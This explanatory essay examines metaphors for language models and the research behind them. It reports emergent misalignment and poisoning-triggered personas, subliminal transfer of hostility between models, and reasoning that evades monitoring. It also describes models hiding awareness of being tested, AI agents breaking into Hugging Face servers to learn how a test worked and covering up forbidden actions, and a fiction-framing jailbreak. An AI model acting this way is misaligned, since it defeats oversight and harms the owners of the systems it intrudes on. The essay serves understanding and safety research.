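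The triggers for this bad behavior are not ones that a scheming agent would choose, even though behaving well in tests and badly elsewhere is just what people fear from a hidden agent. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish and contained poison. The model was harmless when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were hostile when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The fishing trip is relevant only because it resembles the training data, and it offers no special opportunity to escape or gain power. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas", which appear only in some contexts. For anyone who relies on safety tests, this is nearly as bad as a hidden agent, because the tests can miss it in much the same way.

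### How much should a hostile answer change our minds?

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone thinks there is a 0.3 probability that a model contains a hidden agent and a 0.7 probability that any hostility would come from a shift in persona, and ignores other explanations. After each piece of evidence, we multiply each probability by how likely the evidence would be if that explanation were true, then rescale the two results to add up to 1.

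| Evidence | Likelihood if hidden agent | Likelihood if persona shift | Probability of hidden agent afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 0.30 |
| The model turns hostile after training on bad code | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.34 |
| The hostility disappears when the training requests ask for the bad code | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.07 |

For the first piece of evidence, the products are 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and 0.18 is 34% of their total. The hostile answers are shocking, but they raise the probability only slightly from 30% because they were about equally likely under both explanations. The second piece of evidence accounts for most of the change, because a shift in persona should depend on what the examples imply about the Assistant, whereas an agent with its own goals would have little reason to care whether the requests mentioned a class.

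The second pair of likelihoods is debatable. Someone who gives more weight to the hostility that returned in GPT-4.1 might prefer 0.3 and 0.5, which would leave the probability at 0.24. A defender of the metaphor could also argue that a patient agent would stay hidden whatever the requests said, and set the two likelihoods equal. But a patient agent would also be less likely to start praising Nazis after training on bad Python code, so the 0.6 in the first step would have to be lower.

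The probability of a hidden agent would rise if we found something that a persona shift is unlikely to produce. For example, models trained on quite different bad data might all have the same specific goal, and still work towards it after researchers suppressed the villain features. Or a network writing as a character other than the Assistant might steer events towards an outcome the Assistant does not want. The coin-flip experiment came close to this, but the preference it revealed was the Assistant's. A finding with a likelihood of 0.5 if there is a hidden agent and 0.05 if there is not would raise the probability from 0.07 to a little over 0.4.

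### When the character really does give way

Sydney and the insecure-code models still wrote as characters, though unpleasant ones. In other cases the network stops writing as the Assistant altogether, and "a mask coming off" describes these better.

Some apparent examples are less clear. Researchers can search automatically for strings of near-gibberish that make a model comply with harmful requests. No reasonable person would become more willing to help with a crime after reading such a string, so the character may seem to have vanished. But the searches look for strings that make the reply open with something like "Sure, here's", and a reply that opens that way is likely to go on to comply. Marks and colleagues think the network is still writing the Assistant, but badly, as a drunk author might write a character.

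The Assistant does seem to disappear in a 2023 experiment by Nasr and others, which Marks and colleagues describe. A chatbot asked to repeat a word such as "company" many times eventually stopped and produced text that resembled its pretraining data. Marks and colleagues also sent Claude Opus 4.5 a message containing only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, which programmers use as a placeholder for text to be filled in later. The model replied with many lines of Python, apparently the rest of a script for sending requests to Anthropic's models. It treated the message as part of a file and continued it, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with the request for a poem about cats.

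These cases can't rule out a cautious hidden agent, which might have no reason to show itself at such a moment. But they are the nearest thing we have to seeing a chatbot without its character, and the output contains no threats or longing for freedom. Sydney's speech about wanting to be alive depended on the model playing a character.

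## How alien are language models?

@TetraspaceWest's main claim in explaining the drawing to the *New York Times* was that a language model thinks differently from people, in a way people don't understand. "Alien" can mean at least three things. A model might behave as no person would, its internal workings might be unlike a brain's, or nobody might be able to understand those workings. A pocket calculator is alien only in the second sense, because it gives the answers a careful person would, but by a different method that its engineers fully understand. Nobody fully understands the human brain either, but we don't call other people alien for that reason.

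### Behaviour that looks human

A network trained on human writing will naturally write much like a person, so humanlike behavior is more informative when post-training gave the model no obvious reason for it. Marks and colleagues report that Claude models express distress at repeated requests for harmful content and joy at fixing a difficult bug, though the researchers know of nothing in Claude's post-training that directly encourages this. While playing Pokémon, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes wrote as if it were panicking, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did.

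Frightened people also reason badly, so the panic may be more than a figure of speech. But a losing position could cause both the panicky language and the poor moves. Researchers could test this by inducing the panic while the game is going well, to see whether the moves get worse.

Assistants also describe themselves as human. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". This is weak evidence, because many articles about sugar use the same words, but other examples are stronger. One Claude model ran a vending machine business and promised to deliver a customer's order in person, wearing a blue blazer and red tie. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro and to have made mistakes when copying a number from the screen. Marks and colleagues think this happens because the network builds the Assistant partly from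 human characters, who have clothes and laptops.

Even a very human character might behave oddly in the Assistant's situation, which has few precedents. Milička (2024) points out in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* that a simulated person reasonably expects to have a long-term memory and may be shocked to find it missing. Marks and colleagues add that fiction contains few characters who are comfortable with being switched off or who can coordinate with many copies of themselves.

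### Mistakes that look inhuman

Models that can do advanced mathematics have ranked 9.11 as larger than 9.9. In software versions and numbered chapters, 9.11 comes after 9.9. In 2024, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, examined this mistake in a small Llama model. They found that neurons (single numbers inside a layer) that also respond to dates and Bible verses were active, and that switching them off made the model more accurate. The model seems to have applied an ordinary human convention in the wrong place, as a tired person might.

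Other mistakes come from the way a model receives text. Models have miscounted the letter R in "strawberry" because their input consists of tokens, not letters. A model has to learn separately how each token is spelled. Milička warns against generalizing from such limits, since a future model could divide text differently.

Glitch tokens were a more extreme case. In February 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins described strings that GPT-3 models could not repeat, including "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username. When asked to repeat one, a model might write an unrelated word or an insult. Developers choose a model's tokens by looking for common strings in a collection of text. The likely cause was that these strings were common in that collection but almost absent from the text used for pretraining. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, which starts out random and which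 training adjusts when the token appears. The lists for these tokens had hardly changed, so the rest of the network received input it had never learned to handle.

Marks and colleagues also describe Claude Haiku 4.5 contradicting itself when they asked it whether 3 + 5 = 8. In its private reasoning, the model checked the sum and found it correct. In its reply, it called the sum incorrect, then correct, apologised for the confusion and finally called it true. They suspect the network has a strong bias towards answering "No" to yes-or-no questions about simple arithmetic, perhaps because such questions are often tricks. But the Assistant is supposed to be knowledgeable, so after the "No" the network had to continue a reply that did not fit the character. Marks and colleagues compare this to an actor who has received contradictory stage directions.

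Marks and colleagues' general defence of the persona selection model uses a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The story's author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known the right answer. The number could also be part of a coded message to readers that has nothing to do with the character. Only the coded message would count against the persona selection model. Marks and colleagues think that models' bizarre mistakes are mostly like the first two cases, and that the network is writing a human-like Assistant but isn't capable enough to do it perfectly.

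On this defence, models can behave in alien ways, but the behaviour does not reveal alien aims. This is convincing for these examples, because most have a plausible ordinary cause and none would help the network achieve anything. However, almost any strange behaviour can be explained afterwards as a failed attempt at normal behaviour. A better test is whether the behaviour becomes rarer as networks improve. It should if it comes from failures of execution, whereas a more capable network would pursue an alien aim more effectively. Hägele and colleagues found that larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions, which fits failures of execution.

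### A face made from many faces

In March 2023, Owain Evans compared the output of language models to averaged faces. Blending thousands of portraits produces a face that belongs to no real person but is clearly human. By analogy, a model that blends the writing of millions of people should sound human too.

The LessWrong user Marcello objected that nearly every portrait includes a nose, so the nose in the blended face is based on thousands of real noses, whereas a language model often receives prompts that resemble nothing in its training data. This happens because the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, possible prompts of 20 tokens. A training set of 50 trillion tokens contains at most 5 × 10¹³ passages of that length. Most of the possible prompts are gibberish, but the sensible ones still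 vastly outnumber the passages in the training data.

Models therefore have to extrapolate a long way, and Marcello expected the human face to fall apart when someone looked at it from an unusual angle. He also thought nobody could explain the middle level of a model. People knew what training optimised and how the layers connected, but not how billions of weights produced a personality.

Researchers have since tested models in many unusual ways, and Marcello was right that the Assistant often gives way. Mostly, familiar characters and text have replaced it, or sometimes noise, and no consistent alien character has appeared. When Lu and colleagues pushed models away from the Assistant, the models wrote as economists and mystics. Models trained on insecure code wrote like stock villains. Endless repetition of a word produced something like ordinary web text, and glitch tokens produced nonsense.

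These experiments mostly tested models on subjects that people have written about. Marcello's argument is stronger where models have no human writing to draw on, such as problems no one has been able to solve.

Another commenter pointed out that GPT-4 could write new quines, which are programs that print their own code, without writing out a plan. The planning must have happened in the network's activations. When a model reasons in writing, it imitates human reasoning from its training data, but its internal steps need not resemble anyone's thoughts. The commenter predicted that, because training had developed this hidden kind of thinking, models might start to discuss advanced mathematics well while still showing no sign of being agents. Models have since become very good at mathematics, but developers also began to reward them for correct answers reached through long written reasoning,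 so we can't tell from this success whether the prediction was right.

### Is the network like a brain?

Brains and language models are built differently. Brain cells send pulses to one another and change their connections throughout life, while a language model repeats the same matrix multiplications with weights that stay fixed during use. Systems this different can still represent similar information, and neuroscientists have looked for such similarities between brains and language models.

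In a typical study, such as one by Schrimpf and others (2021), researchers record people's brain activity as they read or hear sentences, and run the same sentences through a language model. They then look for a matrix B that makes

brain response ≈ B × model activation

as accurate as possible for some of the sentences, and test it on the rest. Schrimpf and others found that models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to be better at predicting brain responses.

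A good fit means that the activations contain information also reflected in the brain recordings, but not that the model and the brain process it in the same way. The researchers choose B to get the best fit, so it can pick out whatever is useful in the model and ignore the rest. Critics later found that simple properties, such as sentence length and a word's position in the sentence, could explain much of the fit in some popular datasets.

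We can also compare the concepts a model uses for people with those it uses for the Assistant. Marks and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Templeton and others, which found features for flattery, secrecy and sarcasm that are active when a model reads about people behaving in those ways. Boosting one of these features makes the Assistant behave the same way. The study also found that features for chatbots such as Amazon's Alexa, and for computer-controlled characters in video games, are often active in conversations with the Assistant. The Assistant thus draws partly on nonhuman characters, though people invented these too.

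### Traits that pass through numbers

The clearest example of an inhuman process is subliminal learning, a term from Cloud and others (2025). They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student model on the numbers, which had no apparent connection to owls. Afterwards, the student was more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. Hostility could spread the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations. The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models.

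A very simple model can show why the shared starting point matters. Suppose a model multiplies an input x by its weights w to give the output w·x. The teacher and student both start with weights w, and learning to love owls changes the teacher's weights to w + d. The student then trains to match the teacher's output for x. If we measure its error by squaring the difference between the outputs, one small training step changes the student's weights by

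η(d·x)x,

where η is a small positive number. To see whether this moves the student in the teacher's direction, we multiply the change by d, which gives η(d·x)². A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's new trait, whatever x is about.

For example, let d be (2, 1), let x = (1, −1) stand for a task about numbers, and let q = (1, 0) stand for a question about owls. With η = 0.1, the student's weights change by (0.1, −0.1). Its output for the owl question rises by 0.1, though it trained only on numbers, because both tasks use the first weight.

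If the student starts from different weights w′, the change becomes η((w + d − w′)·x)x. The dot product of this change with d is no longer a square, so the student could move along d or against it. Cloud and others proved a more general result for neural networks that share a starting point and take small steps.

People can't acquire a love of owls from a list of unrelated numbers, as the student model did. This result is also a problem for the persona selection model, which uses the kind of character that would write each reply to predict what a language model will learn. A reader can infer almost nothing from a list of numbers about whether its writer likes owls. If the numbers did contain a subtle clue about the writer's character, a student from a different base model should have been able to learn from it too. Marks and colleagues' explanation of strange mistakes doesn't help either,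 because the student made no mistake and accurately learned something that no human reader could find in the text.

Subliminal learning is a strange way to transmit a trait as ordinary as a love of owls. It may also leave evidence that people can find. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the neurons of fine-tuned models, including some trained by subliminal learning, with those of their base versions to find the neurons responsible for the trained behaviour.

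### Reasoning that becomes harder to read

Reinforcement learning can also make a model's written reasoning strange. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed languages as it worked through problems, and OpenAI's o3 sometimes repeated words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "vantage" in ways that made little sense in English. The general cause is fairly clear. If training rewards only the final answer, nothing in the reward keeps the reasoning readable. Nobody has shown why a model repeats one odd word rather than another. The word might be a private shorthand, or a harmless habit that happened to appear in successful attempts.

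Researchers use the word "neuralese" for model reasoning written in a private language that people can't read. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the persona selection model predicts it. If the network treats its reasoning as the Assistant's thoughts, the reasoning should stay readable, because characters think in ordinary language. If the network treats it as scratch work for producing the Assistant's reply, that reason for it to stay readable doesn't apply.

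A model can also leave its reasoning out of the text. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These reports support the commenter who drew attention to GPT-4's quines, since a growing share of models' reasoning can't simply be read.

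### Can anyone understand what happens inside?

Lindsey's update, published on 3 December 2026, says that his team at Anthropic has changed direction. Its main aim used to be to explain fully how neural networks work by breaking a model into understandable parts and showing how they interact. This has proved difficult, and the team now prioritizes research that could improve safety within 18 months. One reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. According to Smith, Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025.

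Translating a model's internal activity into text is proving more tractable. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model to do this. The first copy, V, receives an activation h and writes a description of it. The second copy, R, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training makes the following error as small as possible:

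error = the distance between h and R(V(h))

If V leaves out something important, R can't recover it, so V learns to write informative descriptions. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings with other methods.

This kind of confirmation is necessary because the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable. V starts as a language model, so it is good at writing plausible text, and it could add an invented detail with little penalty as long as R still recovered the activation. V also has to describe the activation in words, so it may leave out any part that corresponds to no human concept, and that part will add to the remaining error. A fluent English description is therefore poor evidence that a model thinks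 in human concepts.

Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Some researchers are more optimistic about understanding the network itself. Each neuron controls how strongly a layer adds one fixed pattern to its output. Many researchers had given up on studying neurons individually because they seemed to have several unrelated jobs. One famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that this view was mostly mistaken. He counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately and estimated that, in Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these sides have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained.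 In 2023, an automated project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure.

According to Cammarata, neurons often seem to detect unrelated things because they develop offshoots of their original function during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", where the "i" and "y" are no longer adjacent. Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think this combination was random.

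Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested part of it on a different Qwen model, using AI agents to write short descriptions of neurons. With these descriptions, another model could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of sampled cases.

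A model can be hard to understand even if its individual neurons are interpretable. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented related concepts. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has far more neurons, so it needed about twenty times as many. Even if every neuron had a clear label, a complete explanation of one prediction would be much longer for the largest model than for the smallest.

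This evidence suggests that a complete explanation of a language model would be extremely long, and that researchers are slowly getting better at finding partial ones. It doesn't support the idea that language models are unknowable. We don't have complete explanations of people either, but we can explain a neighbour's lie by a motive such as embarrassment without knowing what each brain cell did. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour in AI assistants to come from similarly familiar traits, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. If they are right, people could often understand why a model did something without a full account of its mechanisms. Subliminal learning shows that this won't always work, because the student model's love of owls can't be explained by its character.

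### Does a monster avoid human terms?

Some people, including the team at Lightcone, use the shoggoth to avoid thinking of a model as a person. Milička argues that the image fails at this. He accepts that it captures how easily a model changes form, along with a certain inhumanness, but calls it "not truly deanthropomorphizing, but rather dehumanizing". It still places models on a scale of human qualities, near the bottom. Calling a model cold-hearted makes the same mistake, because only something that could be warm-hearted can be cold-hearted. He says a model can't be cold-hearted for the same reason that a single atom can't be hot.

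The drawing seems to disturb viewers because they judge the creature as a kind of person. They notice that it lacks a human face and has put on a false one, which wouldn't matter otherwise. A diagram of matrices is less human than any monster, but nobody would find it sinister.

Milička is less convincing about why people use the image. He says its main users are groups who feel threatened by AI and want to demean it, and he compares their attitude to hostility towards neighbouring peoples. He gives little evidence for this, and many of the meme's fans don't fit the description. Scott Alexander used the shoggoth to argue that people are prediction engines too, and others bought it as a plush toy.

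Milička applies the image to the characters a model writes, whereas Alexander uses it for the network, as do Marks and colleagues. Milička thinks we should never describe a network in human terms except as a metaphor. The drawing can make the network seem too human by giving it a body, eyes and a reason to wear a disguise.

Milička briefly considers a demon as a better comparison for the characters. People expect a demon to have human traits and desires, and are not surprised when it suddenly becomes inhuman in some respect. An assistant that apologises politely while getting 3 + 5 wrong fits this description reasonably well. He rejects the demon too, because it encourages fear, which he considers the wrong approach even to AI safety.

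## What do the rival metaphors show and hide?

Milička's demon is one of many alternatives to the shoggoth. Some are older than the shoggoth drawing, and several were coined in arguments about something else. Each makes some behaviour of language models easier to expect and other behaviour easier to miss.

### Copies and imitations

The best-known alternative, the stochastic parrot ("stochastic" means that chance plays a part), appeared in March 2021, almost two years before the drawing. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) described a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of language from its training data, using probabilities about how they combine but "without any reference to meaning".

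*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* argued against researchers who took high scores on language tests as proof that models understood language. When people read a stranger's words, they imagine a writer with beliefs and something to convey. They do the same with a model's output, where, on this account, no such writer exists. Mitchell (2026), one of the paper's co-authors, defends the original point in *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot*, although the title sounds like a retraction. It is an error to infer intelligence from fluent language, and the parrot was a name for that error. The warning is still useful, since anyone who remembered it would have been slower to take Sydney's declaration of love as sincere.

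The claim about meaning has held up less well. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, point out that it depends on a theory in which words get their meaning from speakers' intentions and from things outside language. On a rival theory, a word's meaning comes from its relationships with other words, and text is full of those. They also cite an experiment by Li and others, who trained a GPT-like model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. From this training alone, the model developed an internal representation of the board, and altering that representation affected its behaviour.

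Training has changed too. The parrot paper took its theory of meaning from a 2020 paper by Bender and Koller. Gyges notes in *Polly Wants a Better Argument* that Bender and Koller made an exception for computer code that comes with tests of whether it works. They accepted that a model could partly learn what such code means. Developers now routinely train models on tests of this kind. Gyges also writes that every major frontier model since GPT-4 has trained on images or other non-text data. That claim is too broad, because DeepSeek-R1 handled only text, though it was also trained on answers that a program had checked.

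People who picture a parrot may expect a model to be right only by luck. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’* reports a November 2024 lecture in which Bender said that correct output is "just by chance" and compared asking a model to asking a Magic 8 Ball. That toy gives one of twenty answers whatever the question is, so it couldn't tell a famous name from an unknown one, which Claude 3.5 Haiku did with Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin. It also couldn't do the advanced mathematics that models do now.

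*Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) extends the parrot metaphor to AI agents, which write and run code and call on other models. It describes them as parrots stacked into a "stochastic flock", whose errors pile up unnoticed until something breaks. If each step of a 50-step job has an independent 98% chance of going right, the whole job has a 36% chance of going right. Agents that check one another's work can improve on this, and Salvaggio accepts that such designs have solved some of the older reliability problems. His main complaint is about who bears the burdens of the technology, and it applies even if the technology is useful.

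Making Science Public's *Stochastic flock* (2026) quotes a reader's objection to the new flock metaphor. A flock does things that no single bird intends, so anyone who uses the metaphor seems to accept that the whole can do more than its parts, which the parrot metaphor ruled out. The article adds that some agent systems have a coordinating program, which starlings lack. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face influenced one another much as birds do, but they also ran experiments for one another's benefit, which nobody would expect of a flock.

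In Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks*, Salvaggio says he has stepped back from using the parrot to describe agents, partly because people often stop listening once they hear the phrase. Bender suggested to him that the phrase had become so divisive partly because of misogyny.

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to an image file that has lost detail to save space (*ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, 2023). He begins with a photocopier error from 2013. Workers at a German construction company copied a floor plan with three rooms of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, and the copy labelled all three 14.13. The machine had saved space by storing a single image for patches that looked alike. The wrong numbers were sharp, so they were harder to notice than smudges would have been. Chiang explained the false facts that chatbots invent as the same kind of error.

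A rough calculation supports the comparison. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. If it was trained on 15 trillion tokens of about four characters each, the training text comes to about 60 terabytes. That is over 400 times the model's size, so the model can't have stored most of the text word for word.

Compression can also save space without losing detail. Chiang himself noted that the best way to compress a million sums is to work out the rules of arithmetic, though he took models' mistakes with large numbers as a sign that they hadn't. Claude 3.5 Haiku turned out to be somewhere in between, because it estimates a sum roughly but gets the last digit exactly.

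The JPEG metaphor also leaves out reinforcement learning. Chiang was describing what a network retains from the web, so someone who relied on the metaphor today would underestimate what models learn afterwards by attempting problems and having a program check the results.

### Actors, puppets and a game of twenty questions

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) proposed that a chatbot plays a character who believes and wants things, so that people could use those words about chatbots without taking them literally. Suppose a model's training data ends before Argentina won the football World Cup in December 2022, and the model says France are the champions. The model is playing a well-informed person from before the final, so we can explain the mistake without deciding whether the network believes anything.

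They also saw a weakness in the metaphor. "Role-play" suggests an actor who has studied one part in advance, whereas a language model keeps many possible characters open and narrows them down as the conversation goes on. They illustrated this with twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. A human player chooses an object and sticks to it, but a model may answer the questions without ever choosing one.

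To keep the example small, suppose that a model gives equal weight to eight objects.

1. The user asks the model to think of an object without naming it. The possibilities are an ant, a cat, a whale, an oak, a spoon, a piano, a car and the moon.
2. The user asks whether it is alive. Four of the eight are, so either answer is equally likely. The model answers yes, which leaves the ant, the cat, the whale and the oak.
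3. The user asks whether it is an animal. The model answers yes, as it would three times in four, and the oak drops out.
4. The user asks whether it is bigger than a person. The model answers no, as it would two times in three, which leaves the ant and the cat.
5. The user gives up, and the model reveals that it was thinking of a cat. The user then has the program generate this last reply again, and the model may now reveal an ant.

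Both objects fit every answer, but a player who had chosen the cat would name it each time. Shanahan and colleagues use this only to describe behaviour and take no position on whether the possibilities exist inside the network. But the test bears on that question, because regenerating only the last reply leaves the earlier text and the network's activations for it unchanged. If the network had firmly settled on the cat while processing that text, it should name the cat again.

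Getting the same object every time would prove less, because the cat might be the most likely answer anyway. A better test would be to ask for the object after each question, in separate copies of the conversation, and see whether it changes.

By analogy, there may be no fact about which character a chatbot is playing until the text determines it. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that a jailbroken chatbot shows that the network can produce an unpleasant character, and that it is a mistake to see an entity with its own agenda in what is "role-play all the way down".

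Part of this is out of date. Shanahan and colleagues noted that a model could commit to an object by writing it in a hidden monologue, and many models now reason privately before they reply. A model that writes "cat" there can stick to it if the program keeps the note. They also asserted, without testing it, that the simulator has no goals at all. That claim was about base models, and it fits poorly with the coin-flip experiment, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the Assistant's preferred task while writing as the user. The word "role-play" can also make a model sound harmless. Shanahan and colleagues warn against this, because a model that is only playing at acting for itself can still send real emails.

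The LessWrong user RogerDearnaley had earlier thought of the shoggoth as made entirely of masks. In January 2024 he proposed a more detailed theatre metaphor that he had developed with Quentin Feuillade-Montixi. In it, the base model is a stage with no aims. Given the opening of a play, it produces animatronic dolls that act out the rest. The dolls have human motives, but they glitch in ways that people don't.

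The doll metaphor separates how likely the network rates an answer from how confident the chatbot sounds, which a chatbot's tone tends to blur. Suppose the network is writing the part of a doctor and gives three diagnoses probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. It may still assign a very high probability to the doctor sounding confident, so the doll states a weak guess firmly. The guess and the tone come from separate predictions, though someone who pictures a single speaker would call this bluffing.

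Post-training adds a puppeteer. If Stephen King wrote all the example replies, every assistant the stage produced would have some of his style. In practice an organisation writes and rates the examples, and its blind spots affect all the dolls. Reinforcement learning then alters the puppeteer by rewarding whatever scores well. Dearnaley compared this to brain surgery by someone blindfolded, and feared it could produce something alien or manipulative.

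The puppeteer image shows how different characters could share a bias, but it places the puppeteer above an unchanged stage, whereas post-training changes the weights that make up the stage. Dearnaley also predicted that a secret goal would fade during training if the model never acted on it, because nothing would maintain it. An experiment on deliberately deceptive models, published at about the same time, detected no such decay. He suggested that the decay might be too slow to see.

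### Libraries, markets and bureaucracies

Farrell and Shalizi kept the shoggoth but used it to describe markets and bureaucracies as well as language models. They were answering people who feared that language models would soon become a superhuman intelligence and replace us. In the longer version of their essay, Farrell argues that vast, inhuman systems for processing information arrived two centuries ago, with the modern market and bureaucracy. Markets use knowledge scattered among millions of buyers and sellers, and bureaucracies sort people's lives into categories. Both discard most of the detail, and no individual can grasp the whole. A language model does much the same with text, so the monster behind its mask is made of what people have said and written.

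Shalizi's *On Shoggothim* (Three-Toed Sloth, 2023) compares models to library catalogues instead of minds, an idea he credits to the psychologist Alison Gopnik. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) calls the debate about models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived". Three-Toed Sloth (2025) defines a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas pass between minds, as writing and sound recording did.

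These comparisons draw attention to things the monster metaphor leaves out, such as who wrote the training text and who controls the resulting system. They also make it easy to see how a system could harm people without wanting to, as a benefits office does when it wrongly refuses someone a benefit.

The library is the weakest of the three metaphors. Freire and colleagues report Lederman's objection that a library passes on what it holds, whereas a language model reorganises it and can produce new combinations. The metaphor also hides what models can do as agents, because a library does nothing until someone uses it. *AI as Social Technology*, published in May 2026, builds on the earlier article and rejects the idea that large models will develop into agents with motives of their own as a "category error". Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers to find out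 how a test worked.

The bureaucracy metaphor fits this case better. An office that has to meet a target may manipulate its own statistics, even if none of its staff would defend the practice. But Shalizi himself points out that markets and states run on human beings, whereas a language model only takes in what they have produced. A model therefore lacks one of the ordinary checks on institutions, which is that an official can refuse an order or talk to a journalist.

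### The void and the ghost

The essay "the void", published in June 2025 by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, is about what the Assistant character lacks. It begins with early experiments in which researchers gave a base model sample conversations with a helpful AI. No such assistant existed in 2021, so the network had to continue the story of a character that nobody had properly written. The samples established how the character spoke, but hardly anything about what it cared about or what its existence was like. nostalgebraist argued that later post-training never really filled this gap, so models had to fill it from the conversation and from older stories about AI.

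This would explain why some models accept almost any identity that their instructions give them. It fits less well with the orderly preferences that Mazeika and colleagues found. Consistent choices don't prove that a model has a rich character, but an empty character should not have produced such a stable ranking. The gap is also narrowing, because newer models train on years of text about real assistants, and developers write much longer descriptions of the characters they want.

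In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote that AI companies were summoning ghosts instead of building animals. He was responding to Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who wanted machines that learn from their own experience as animals do. An animal inherits the results of evolution and learns by living in a body, while a language model is first trained on documents that people left behind. The ghost metaphor therefore leads us to expect a mind that has read about things, such as swimming, without ever experiencing them.

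The ghost metaphor fits less well as models spend more of their training attempting tasks and learning from the outcome. Karpathy allowed that they might become more like animals over time. A ghost is also usually the ghost of a particular person with unfinished business, so taking the metaphor further than he did suggests a single hidden entity with a secret purpose, as the mask and monster metaphor does.

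### The metaphors side by side

| Metaphor | Separable surface? | Number of entities | Intent | Alienness | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoggoth | Yes, a mask | One | Implied, and often hostile | Extreme | Post-training changes the whole network |
| Operating system | Yes, characters run on top | Many characters, no agent beneath | Only in the characters | Low in the characters | Preferences the network may have itself |
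| Stochastic parrot | No | One mimic | None | Low | Internal models of the world, and practice on checked tasks |
| Stochastic flock | No | Many, without a leader | None | Moderate | Shared aims and central coordination |
| Blurry JPEG | No | None | None | Low | Skills, and all training after the web |
| Role-play | Yes, roles change | Many possible characters | Only acted | Human roles, inhuman player | Traits that persist across roles |
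| Stage and puppeteer | Partly | Many dolls and one puppeteer | In the dolls and perhaps the puppeteer | Higher after reinforcement learning | Post-training alters the stage too |
| Library, market, bureaucracy | No | Many people, no single mind | None of its own | Inhuman scale, human content | Models that act without anyone consulting them |
| Void | Yes, manners around a gap | None at the centre | Unspecified | Low, filled with human material | Stable traits and preferences |
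| Ghost | No | Suggests one | Unclear | Partly human | Learning by trial and error |

Some of these metaphors are compatible because they describe different things. The JPEG describes what pretraining keeps, the puppeteer what post-training adds, and the flock what happens when companies connect several models. The shoggoth conflicts most sharply with the views on which only characters have goals, since both are about where a finished assistant's aims come from.

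### One request in two wordings

Suppose an assistant refuses to tell a user how to pick a lock, then explains in detail when the user asks how a locksmith in a short story would open the same door. Before choosing a metaphor, we should check whether the new wording gave the assistant a good reason to answer, since a human locksmith might also help a novelist and turn away a stranger. If the new wording gave it no good reason, the metaphors suggest quite different ways for us to respond.

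The parrot metaphor suggests that the refusal followed certain words and that the story didn't contain them. The sensible response would be to put a separate filter on the output and hold the company responsible for it. The JPEG metaphor suggests that the model has kept only a rough outline of what to refuse. If so, we would also expect it to make mistakes in the other direction, such as refusing to explain how to "kill" a stuck computer program, and the remedy would be more training examples near the boundary.

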